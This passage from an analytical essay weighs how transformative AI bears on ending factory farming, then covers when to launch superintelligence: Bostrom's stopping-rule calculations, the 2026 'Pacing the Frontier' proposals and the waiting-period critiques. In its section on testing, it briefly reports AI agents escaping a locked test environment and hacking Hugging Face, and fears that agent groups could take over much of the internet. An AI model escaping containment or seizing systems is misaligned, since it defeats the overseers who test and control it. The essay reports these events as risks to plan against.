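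New products take longest. Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks, may take another decade or more to replace much animal farming. Research on how to help wild animals has a similar timeline, often fifteen years or more.

### Why AI might end factory farming

Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, expect farmed animals to lose their economic value in a world transformed by AI. Just as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons, some technology, perhaps one nobody has thought of, will probably replace chickens. The animal charity Anima International asked for the review. Lizka and West mostly think about AI rather than animals, and they spent about three days on it.

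Biology gives some support to this view. A chicken turns only about a third of the protein in its feed into meat, because it also has to grow bones and stay alive. Commenters on *Cultivating hope* inferred that cultivated meat might eventually cost as little as a third as much as chicken, though one of them expected this to be incredibly hard to achieve. If advanced AI solves the engineering problems, farming animals could become an expensive way to make the same food. Advocates could then provide relief until the change came, or make it come sooner, but they would not be needed to end factory farming.

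### Why it might not

AI and robots would make ordinary meat cheaper too. If ordinary and cultivated meat both cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes, people will eat whichever they prefer, and many prefer what seems natural. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that advanced AI makes good cultivated meat possible. If there is a 70 per cent chance that consumers would then switch to it from most farmed meat, the overall chance of the switch is 56 per cent, but if the chance that they would switch is only 40 per cent, the overall chance is 32 per cent.

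In *What could AI mean for animals?*, an earlier Open Philanthropy newsletter, Bollard describes the meat industry's discouraging record. Producers quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, which saved them money, but largely ignored inventions that would spare pigs surgical castration or let hatcheries avoid killing male chicks. A Microsoft system helped one shrimp producer raise its output per acre by half, presumably by crowding the shrimp. Bollard also points out that the world could already afford to end factory farming many times over.

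US law directs the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products, which supports farmers' incomes when demand falls. Lizka and West worry that more laws of this kind, perhaps enforced by AI, could preserve factory farming after people stop wanting the meat. They compare this with American dockworkers who negotiated contracts that still pay them after machines took over their work.

### What has happened to cultivated meat

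The most detailed evidence is in *AI and cultivated meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities. Investment in cultivated meat fell from about $1 billion in 2021 to $74 million in 2025. Some of the fall followed a general decline in venture capital, and about half of the remaining venture capital in 2025 went to AI companies. *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (The Week, 2026) attributes the decline to high costs, slow regulation, sceptical consumers and difficulty scaling up.

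Believer Meats was one of five companies that had received about half of the cultivated meat industry's venture capital by 2023, according to Flynn (2026), in *Sunday Edition*. It won American approval and built a factory able to make 12,000 tonnes a year, then filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. In Singapore, the first country to allow the sale of cultivated meat, a court ordered the seizure of GOOD Meat's bioreactors. They were never put into operation and will go to auction on 15 December 2026 (Watson (2026), in *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction*).

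Costs have nevertheless fallen a lot. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, Friedrich (2026) recalls sharing a chicken nugget in 2016 that he guesses cost about $15,000. In March 2025, more than 60 people from Washington politics ate a five-course dinner built around cultivated meatballs and salmon. The consultancy Arthur D. Little thinks cultivated meat is nearing the price of ordinary meat (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026, *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?*). But many of the lowest cost figures come from companies looking for investors, and Rethink Priorities could not easily verify them.

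Eight American states, home to about a fifth of Americans, have banned the sale of cultivated meat, three of them temporarily. Italy and Hungary have also banned it. In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend Florida's ban, which carries criminal penalties (Regulatory Oversight's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Against Preemption Challenge* (2026)). The judge compared it to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat (Bloomberg Law's *Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods' Appeal* (2026)). Animal advocates may find the comparison uncomfortable, because they want states to keep the power to ban foie gras. A lawsuit against the Texas ban is going ahead while the ban stays in force (FOX 7 Austin's *Challenge to Texas lab-grown meat ban can move forward, federal judge says* (2026)).

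A ban across the European Union would matter more. Four member states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block the approval of a new food. Italy, France and Austria, which together wrote a note of concern about cultivated meat in 2024, have about 30 per cent, so they would need only one more fairly large country.

Too little cultivated meat has reached shops to measure demand properly, and surveys are a poor substitute for sales data. In one study, people choosing hypothetical meals picked a meat-free one 59 per cent of the time, but meat-free meals made up 36 per cent of real sales. In a separate tasting study, people preferred a burger that researchers had told them was cultivated, although it was ordinary beef. This suggests that the idea of cultivated meat alone doesn't spoil the taste, at least for people willing to try it.

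Rethink Priorities finds that AI could help most with the science, such as designing cheaper liquids to feed the cells. It might cut six to twelve months from an approval process that takes about two and a half years. It has no obvious use against bans or consumers' distrust, and meat producers could use the same tools in their own campaigns. These findings cover only the next five years and assume that transformative AI does not arrive in that time.

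### A world too strange to forecast

Both forecasts assume that shoppers, supermarkets and legislatures will still exist after the transformation. A commenter on *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* found it very hard to say anything about political opposition to a food in a world where almost everyone is unemployed. The author agreed that most of the essay's conclusions would fail if superintelligence came soon after human-level AI.

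Lizka and West therefore advise advocates to ignore anything a project might achieve after the transformation, unless they have a specific reason to think its effects would survive. Their example is a promise by McDonald's to use only cage-free eggs. Bollard, commenting on the review, imagined six possible worlds in 2050. In three of them the promise no longer matters, because there are no physical humans left, people eat completely different food, or they no longer want McDonald's. In the other three it still matters, because McDonald's survives a radical change, AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, or human-level AI never arrives. Bollard did not think the first three were obviously more likely.

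Michael Dickens, another commenter, gave a 65 per cent chance to the end of physical humanity alone, mostly through everyone dying, and a 15 per cent chance to a complete change in food. The promise has roughly an even chance of mattering in 2050 on Bollard's view, and less than a one in five chance on Dickens's.

West answered Bollard that a 40 per cent rise in egg prices is already enough of an excuse for companies to drop such promises, and that new robot managers would have a better one. A company that could run restaurants without people would probably also find a more profitable system than battery cages, and that system might be crueller. Michael St Jules, an animal welfare researcher, pointed out that if people survive, most of them will be the same people who grew up eating at McDonald's. Ten years of rapid invention might change their tastes very little.

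### A reform now or a product later

Suppose the transformation has a constant hazard rate of 10 per cent a year and ends whatever good a project was doing. A welfare reform that begins in year 3 starts in time only if three years pass without the transformation. A new product that is ready in year 12 needs twelve such years:

reform: 0.9³ ≈ 0.73

product: 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

Once started, each has an expected duration of about ten years. The product must therefore relieve about 2.6 times as much suffering a year as the reform (0.73 / 0.28) to be worth as much.

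| First benefit | Chance of starting before the transformation | Suffering relieved per year needed to equal the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 19 months (shrimp stunners) | 85% | 0.9 times |
| Year 3 (welfare reform) | 73% | equal |
| Year 5 (slow corporate campaign) | 59% | 1.2 times |
| Year 12 (new product) | 28% | 2.6 times |
| Year 15 (wild animal research) | 21% | 3.5 times |

Those figures account only for timing. If the reform also has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding and the product has a 10 per cent chance, the product must relieve about 13 times as much suffering to match the reform. Suppose the reform would halve the suffering of 10 million hens. For the same money, the product would then have to spare about 65 million animals, or 0.3 per cent of those on factory farms. Even that share could be hard to reach. One analysis cited by Rethink Priorities estimated that growing about 0.3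 per cent of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the whole pharmaceutical industry.

The result also depends on the assumption of a constant hazard. On Ord's forecast, which has a median date of 2038 and a long tail, the reform has a 90 per cent chance of starting before the transformation and the product has a 50 per cent chance. If the product does arrive in time, its expected period of use is longer than the reform's, because if AI has not come by 2038 it may well take much longer. Over the next hundred years, the expected period of use before the transformation is roughly 28 years for the reform and 22 for the product. To match the reform, the product then needs to relieve only about 1.3 times as much suffering a year. This ratio is much the same if each would be useful for only twenty years anyway.

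Anima International's own estimate of its work in Poland assumed that companies' promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West replaced this with a discount of about 10 per cent a year to allow for AI, which reduced the median to 9 years. They also suggest a rule they call very simplistic, which gives no credit to work that pays off after more than ten years. Under that rule, the product is worth nothing. Grilo calculated that if stunners would otherwise be useful for ten years, they keep 84 per cent of their value under a ten-year limit and 34 per cent under a five-year one.

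### Why ten-year projects look worst

Advocates can try to help farmed animals before advanced AI transforms the world or afterwards. They know roughly how shops, farms and parliaments behave now, but work aimed at the period before the transformation has to finish quickly. Any success afterwards might last extremely long, but almost nobody can say which of today's actions would help then. A project that needs ten years to change the egg industry will probably finish too late to help before the transformation, and nobody designed it for the conditions that follow.

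The few projects whose effects might outlast the transformation mostly involve lock-in, because a rule that is hard to change may survive when companies and habits do not. Harris mentions forbidding factory farms on other planets and preventing an EU-wide ban on cultivated meat, which could last for decades. In 2022 a programme in North Carolina called "Nuggets in Mars" was already preparing teachers to talk about animal farming in space. Lizka and West would give more attention to wild animals, since people in a transformed world may keep animals mainly for sentimental reasons.

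Rules that sound kind to animals can have bad effects if they last. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth would protect every being from genetic changes that threaten its integrity. West thinks making this protection permanent would probably be a mistake, because it would stop people from altering farmed animals to feel less pain, much as Pearce hopes to do for humans.

Advocates also try to make AI systems care more about animals. Developers might drop such changes if customers complained that a model wouldn't explain how to cook veal, and may train later systems in a completely different way. Lizka and West think this work suits people who are already well placed to do it, but would not move money from other promising projects to pay for it.

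### Against working only for quick results

Some advocates who expect AI to transform the world do not think this is a decisive reason to drop slower work. Few people think there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the next ten years will pass without drastic change. Even at 10 per cent, a slow project is better if it would do more than ten times as much good as a quick one that is certain to pay off, or more than five times as much if the quick one has only an even chance. One commenter on the review thought it more than 50 per cent likely that AI's effects would take over ten years or be less radical. At 50 per cent, a slow project would need to do only twice as much good to match a quick one that is sure to work.

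On this view, AI raises the value of quick projects relative to slower ones by a factor of perhaps three or four. That is enough to change the ranking of two projects that were close, but not to rule out every project that takes more than ten years. Estimates of how much each project helps animals are often uncertain by a much larger factor.

AI is only one of the things that can go wrong. A fifteen-year project also needs, for example, donors to keep giving, governments to stay stable and officials to keep listening to scientists. If it depends on five such conditions, and each has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year, the project has an almost 10 per cent chance of failing each year even without AI. This makes slow projects look worse than their supporters usually assume, but advocates who have accepted those risks for years should not treat the risk from AI as a wholly different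 kind of objection.

*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about AI. It estimates a more than 20 per cent chance that transformative AI will show people how to make cultivated meat within 15 years, and that work against factory farming would then become two to ten times as cost-effective. It therefore recommends that advocates invest most of their money and build capacity now. If the chance were exactly 20 per cent and cost-effectiveness otherwise stayed the same, a dollar kept for later would do between 1.2 and 2.8 times as much good as a dollar spent now, before interest. The calculation about reforms and products assumes that advocates lose their influence when the transformation comes, while this paper assumes that their influence may be greatest then. A donor who is unsure which assumption is right has little reason to save everything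 or to spend everything.

### Whether early victories shape what follows

Harris, who moved from farmed animal work to AI, thinks switching to immediate results is a reasonable response but is less optimistic about it than about the alternatives. If advocates give up slower campaigns, factory farming is less likely to be nearly abolished by the time transformative AI arrives. He thinks abolishing it by then would matter far more for the long run than reducing suffering over the next few years.

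Bollard gives one reason why it might. As long as humans control AI, their values will decide how they use it, and people who have stopped caging hens may be less willing to build something worse. In a footnote to the review, Lizka very tentatively suggests that treating animals better as soon as possible might do about as much to make future AI systems care about animals as trying to influence their training directly. If so, quick reforms have some lasting value that the calculation above leaves out, and the best reforms may be those the public notices. Stunning shrimp, for example, relieves suffering quickly but may have less of this lasting value because few people will ever hear of it.

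Nobody has shown that reforms change values in this way. A reform might also satisfy people and make them less interested in going further. Arizona's cage-free rule did not last long enough to test the idea.

### What evidence would decide

Sales in places that allow cultivated meat could settle part of the argument. If cultivated meat becomes as cheap and tasty as farmed meat and people still buy as much farmed meat, the technology alone will not end factory farming as long as consumers are people like us. Researchers would have to measure how much less farmed meat people buy, since cultivated meat might mostly attract people who already eat plant-based substitutes. If cultivated meat quickly replaces farmed meat and states then repeal their bans, the barriers Bollard describes are weaker than they seem.

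Advocates can also test West's discount by checking how many companies keep their promises after a sharp rise in egg prices, a change of owner or the automation of their management. If most do, the discount is too steep. To find out whether victories shape values, researchers could compare attitudes in places that adopted reforms with attitudes in similar places that narrowly rejected them. They could also check whether a concern for animals that developers add to one AI model remains in its successors.

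This could improve the estimate of how long present methods will work. It would not show what people or machines will want after a complete transformation, so it cannot refute those who think that world is beyond forecasting. Lizka and West suggest commissioning a forecast to replace their ten-year rule. The forecasters would have to predict how long egg companies, courts and shoppers will keep behaving roughly as they do now, and that period could end many years before or after transformative AI arrives.

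## When to launch superintelligence

The people building transformative AI have some choice about when it arrives, while animal advocates can only guess. Developers can hurry, or they can hold back a finished system while researchers make it safer. How long they should wait depends on how quickly the research reduces the danger, and even more on whose interests they count.

### The price of a second's delay

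Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the energy that stars pour into empty space, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Using technology that engineers have so far only outlined, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second. Simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so the supercluster could support

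10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, putting off the settlement of the supercluster by a century loses 10³⁸ lives, and putting it off by a second loses about 10²⁹. Anyone who doubts that a simulation can be a person can imagine ten billion biological humans around each star instead. A second's delay then loses more than 10¹³ lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, even though these figures seem to make faster technology the most valuable goal. Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of a future that lasts a billion, whereas a disaster that stopped humanity from ever settling space would lose all of it. Lowering existential risk by a single percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

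The argument assumes that the stars burn out on a fixed schedule, as in the fixed-end version of Ord's advancement formula, that the extra people would have lives worth living, and that creating happy people is a benefit. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist anyway, nobody loses anything when a possible person never exists. Bostrom saw in 2003 that this view would change the answer. People alive today would gain from superintelligence only if they lived to see it, so they would have to weigh the danger of haste against the danger of dying of old age first.

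### Counting only people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how the risks of launching superintelligence compare with the risks of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe for the people in it either. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the patient will soon die of the disease.

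The average person alive today has about 40 years left. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. If medicine developed by a superintelligence kept everyone at that rate permanently, life expectancy would be 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching the system has a chance x of killing everyone at once. Launching now then gives people more years on average than never launching if

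(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 0.97

Someone who wanted only the longest possible life on average should therefore accept any risk of immediate death up to 97 per cent.

The general formula allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. At a constant yearly death rate m, a person can expect to live 1/m more years. Let m₀ and m₁ be the rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

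(1 − x) × q₁ / m₁ > q₀ / m₀

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk if life is no better | If each year is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

Bostrom considers a life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. That estimate is conservative only if superintelligence can stop people from ageing. If it only added twenty years to the average life and didn't otherwise improve life, the acceptable risk would fall to one in three.

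### The stopping rule

Developers can also launch later, when the system is safer. Let P(t) be the chance that a launch in year t succeeds, and let m be the hazard rate of whatever would make success come too late. The chance of getting as far as year t is e^(−mt), so the chance of reaching a successful launch is

W(t) = e^(−mt) × P(t)

W is at its highest when its derivative is zero, which happens when

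P′(t) / P(t) = m

Developers should therefore launch when another year's research would raise the chance of success by only the same percentage as the yearly background hazard. For example, if a year's research would raise the chance of success from 80 to 84 per cent, a proportional rise of 5 per cent, they should wait only if the hazard is below about 5 per cent a year.

Suppose that a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and that research halves this risk every five years. The risk then falls continuously at a rate r of 0.139 a year, and the rule tells us the risk at which to launch:

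risk at launch = m / (m + r)

For a person alive today, m is the chance of dying in any year, or about 2.5 per cent if people have an average of 40 years left. That person should want a launch once the risk has fallen to 15 per cent, which takes about two years. For someone who cares whether humanity survives, and not which individuals do, m is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, this person should want to wait until the risk has fallen to 0.7 per cent, which takes about 24 years.

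| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today reaches a successful launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 years | 15% | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| 4 years | 11% | 80.1% | 88.2% |
| 10 years | 5% | 74.0% | 94.1% |
| 24 years | 0.7% | 54.5% | 96.9% |
| 50 years | 0.02% | 28.6% | 95.1% |

The best launch date for people now alive is only slightly better for them than nearby dates. Waiting four years leaves their prospects the same as launching now and raises humanity's by eight percentage points, so the two views conflict much less over the first few years than over the next twenty.

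The argument from astronomical waste fits the same rule. A year's delay wastes about a billionth of a billion-year future, which adds only a billionth to m. Even if waiting had no other danger, the rule would give a wait of about 124 years in this example, far less than ten million, because by then research would have removed almost all the risk and further delay would gain almost nothing.

### How fast people are dying

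The two-year answer is probably too short, even for people now alive. A death rate of 2.5 per cent would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, and assuming a constant rate puts many of those deaths in the next few years. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, the rule gives a wait of nearly ten years. If the death rate of today's population rises to 1 per cent by the time of the launch, as people get older, the wait is about eight years.

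That is still an average over people with very different prospects. In the same example, anyone with more than a 3.5 per cent chance of dying each year, roughly the risk for someone in their late seventies in a rich country, should want an immediate launch. A healthy 20-year-old would do better to wait nearly two decades. People who are ill or miserable also have less to lose. Bostrom points out that if society gives extra weight to its worst-off members, as many moral theories recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

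Bostrom considers one view that would delay the best launch date by a long time. On this view, a life is complete after about seventy years, so dying at 30 is a tragedy but living to 1,000 adds little. The young would then have much to lose from a risky launch, and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom replies that old age seems worthless mainly because of illness and loneliness. Even now, when researchers asked hospital patients over 80 how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health, more than two-thirds would give up a month at most.

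Better medicine before superintelligence would help people in the meantime and also give them less reason to gamble on an early launch. If doctors could cut the death rate from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent, the wait in the example would grow from two years to more than seventeen.

### Fast and slow safety progress

Slower safety research means a longer wait, but only up to a point. The table uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent and his full formula, which also counts the years people live before the launch.

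| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 18 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace, and mostly when the danger starts high. Very fast research removes most of the danger within a year or two, after which waiting gains almost nothing. If research is very slow, people die faster than the launch becomes safer. If the risk is above 97 per cent and research makes no progress, people now alive would do best never to launch.

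The top row would be very different for someone who counts only extinction. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent, waiting for centuries is worthwhile even if research cuts an 80 per cent risk by only 0.5 per cent a year. Slow progress favours an early launch only for people who expect to die before the research has much effect.

### Discounting and risk aversion

The 97 per cent threshold depends on valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. If people instead care 3 per cent less about each year than about the one before, a life expectancy of 40 years counts as 18 years and one of 1,400 years counts as 33, so the threshold falls to 44 per cent.

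Discounting can make the best wait longer or shorter. These are the waits for a 20 per cent risk that halves every five years:

| | No discounting | Discounting at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Life after launch is no better | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 2.0 years | None |

If superintelligence only makes lives longer, its benefits lie mostly in the distant future, and an impatient person has less reason to risk dying now to get them. But if it also makes each year better, some of the benefit arrives right after launch, and an impatient person doesn't want to delay that. Still, a person who discounts at 3 per cent should not want an immediate launch in this example if the risk were above 28 per cent, however good life would become.

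Most people are also more cautious than these averages imply. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this with a curve from health economics that values extra years less for someone who already has many. It makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. That would lower the original threshold only from 97 to 93 per cent. In his fuller models, ordinary risk aversion makes the best wait somewhat longer but doesn't change the general picture.

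### Speed to capability, then a short pause

The time before superintelligence is launched consists of the years until a system is ready and any pause between then and its release. Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster at the start of the pause. Researchers could then examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research, instead of working on weaker systems and guessing which lessons will carry over. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

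Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year until the system is ready, a year's work on the finished system halves the remaining risk, and the hazards are 2.5 and 0.1 per cent, as before.

| Plan | Chance that a person alive today reaches a successful launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|
| Ready in 5 years, no pause | 74.6% | 84.1% |
| Ready in 5 years, 1-year pause | 79.4% | 91.7% |
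| Ready in 3 years, 1-year pause | 82.7% | 91.1% |

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these numbers, pausing before launch helps whether or not one takes the person-affecting view. Hurrying to get the system ready helps people now alive but makes humanity's survival slightly less likely, because it gives up two years of research to avoid a very small background risk. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the person-affecting view much more than the case for pausing does.

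The pause also gives people time to find out how dangerous the system is. In one version of the model, they start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass lowers the average to about 20 per cent, and one failure raises it to about 80. Developers should then launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures, rather than fix a date in advance. Testing is useful only if they are willing to act on bad results.

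It also requires a system that stays contained. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's own and had escaped from a locked testing environment. If testing a system can itself cause the disaster, part of the danger comes before the launch, and the first months of the pause are less worthwhile.

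### Who is left out

Most moral theories give some weight to future generations, and so do most people. If everyone alive became infertile but was otherwise healthy and happy, nearly everybody would call it a catastrophe, although existing people would lose no years of life. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and does not claim that his results settle policy. The person-affecting view is not absurd as a rough description of how governments behave, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on people who will live in a thousand years. But the choice between two years and 24 depends on that view, and very few voters would agree that human extinction matters only because of the lives it cuts short.

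He also leaves out digital minds. If a successful launch led companies to run billions of systems that could suffer, people now alive might still get their 1,400 years, and the formula would not count the suffering. Including animals could favor either an earlier or a later launch. An early launch would spare them years of factory farming if superintelligence ended it, but could entrench their treatment for a very long time if it did not.

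The formula has no place for survival that is worse than death, either. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one with aims its makers did not intend, might not kill everyone, and he takes this as a reason to tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. A suffering-focused person could draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose there is a chance y that survivors live for 1,400 years in a condition ten times as bad as a good life is good. Launching now then beats never launching only if

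x + 11y < 0.97

so a 9 per cent chance of that outcome is enough to rule out a launch, even if nobody would be killed.

In the example from the beginning, suffering runs at 100 units a year and a bad transformation leads to 10 million units. For someone who counts only suffering, each year of delay adds 100 units, so it is worthwhile only if that year's research lowers the chance of the bad outcome by more than one in 100,000. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every five years, the best wait is about 36 years. This assumes that research makes the bad outcome less likely. Research that turned fatal failures into near misses would make extinction less likely but vast suffering more likely, so someone who counts only suffering would have no reason to wait for it.

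### How a pause could go wrong

It may not be possible to time a pause perfectly, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a clumsy one could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. If governments exempted military work, developers might move to secret projects with less oversight and more destructive aims. If chips and algorithms kept improving while training stopped, AI could advance more suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended. An authority able to enforce a worldwide ban might also be able to entrench itself.

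A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Officials young and healthy enough to wait might postpone the launch, and by the time they were old, younger officials would have replaced them. The requested moratorium on heritable embryo editing has already grown from five years to ten.

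He sees the least danger in a pause by a company that uses some of its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. No new authority has to enforce it, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the leading companies' lead at a few months at most, which may be enough for the first burst of safety research and little else. A longer pause would need agreement between companies or governments.

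### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz), OpenAI supported the effort and said that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to set a pace. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but early work on verification would help keep that option open. A government that began this work only after deciding to slow down would probably start too late.

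In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for companies to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors (recursive self-improvement) and that the escape of OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

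Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's case for pausing late, though Amodei would slow down before superintelligence exists instead of hurrying towards it. He also feels the harm of delay personally, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

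At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

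Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could get longer. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to be expensive.

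### How much time the wait would gain

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would continue working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting nearly six months after every new AI model.

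A four-month delay could still be worthwhile. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 21 million people would die in 126 days, or 0.26 per cent of everyone alive. Even if a successful launch would have saved all of them at once, the delay would be good for people now alive if it cut a 20 per cent risk of extinction by more than about a fifth of a percentage point. In the earlier example, where research halves the risk every five years, the delay would cut the risk by nearly one percentage point.

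Several critics want far more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the figure to 85, and he thinks the driver has to stop. Even if each of the next six generations of Claude models had to wait 14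 days, the total delay would be only twelve weeks.

Much of this disagreement is about the numbers in the stopping rule. If a year or two of research can remove most of the danger, as Amodei hopes, a short delay at the right moment is enough on almost any view. If the danger is high and falls by only a few per cent a year, even people who count only their own lives should want to wait a decade or more. Nobody has measured how fast the danger falls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

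Other critics object to who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the proposals to Congress. Some opponents also think slowing down is futile because someone else will build the same systems.

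The companies have a reason of their own to launch too early. Axios calls their position a prisoner's dilemma: all of them might prefer to slow down together, but each loses ground if it slows down alone. In the stopping rule, a company that dreads being overtaken treats that as part of the background hazard. If it regards being overtaken as a total loss and puts the hazard at 50 per cent a year, it should launch at any risk below

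0.5 / (0.5 + 0.139) ≈ 78%

although people now alive would want to wait until the risk was 15 per cent or less. A waiting period that binds every company removes much of that hazard, and a voluntary one does not.

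## The claim that full automation is inevitable

Amodei and his critics disagree about how long to hold AI back, but they all assume that people can do it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of a company called Mechanize, think people can at most delay it. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that machines will replace all human labour whatever anyone chooses, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to bring it about. They want to hasten it. Mechanize sells automation, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply to work there.

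The claim that full automation is inevitable is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Someone who believes the whole course of AI is settled can only try to change when it happens, but believing only that AI is coming is a good reason to start preparing for it.

### The argument

Barnett and colleagues begin by noting that most inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. They picture all possible technologies as a tree that people discover rather than design, and give two kinds of evidence for this view.

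Inventors often have the same idea at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Isolated societies also end up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army.

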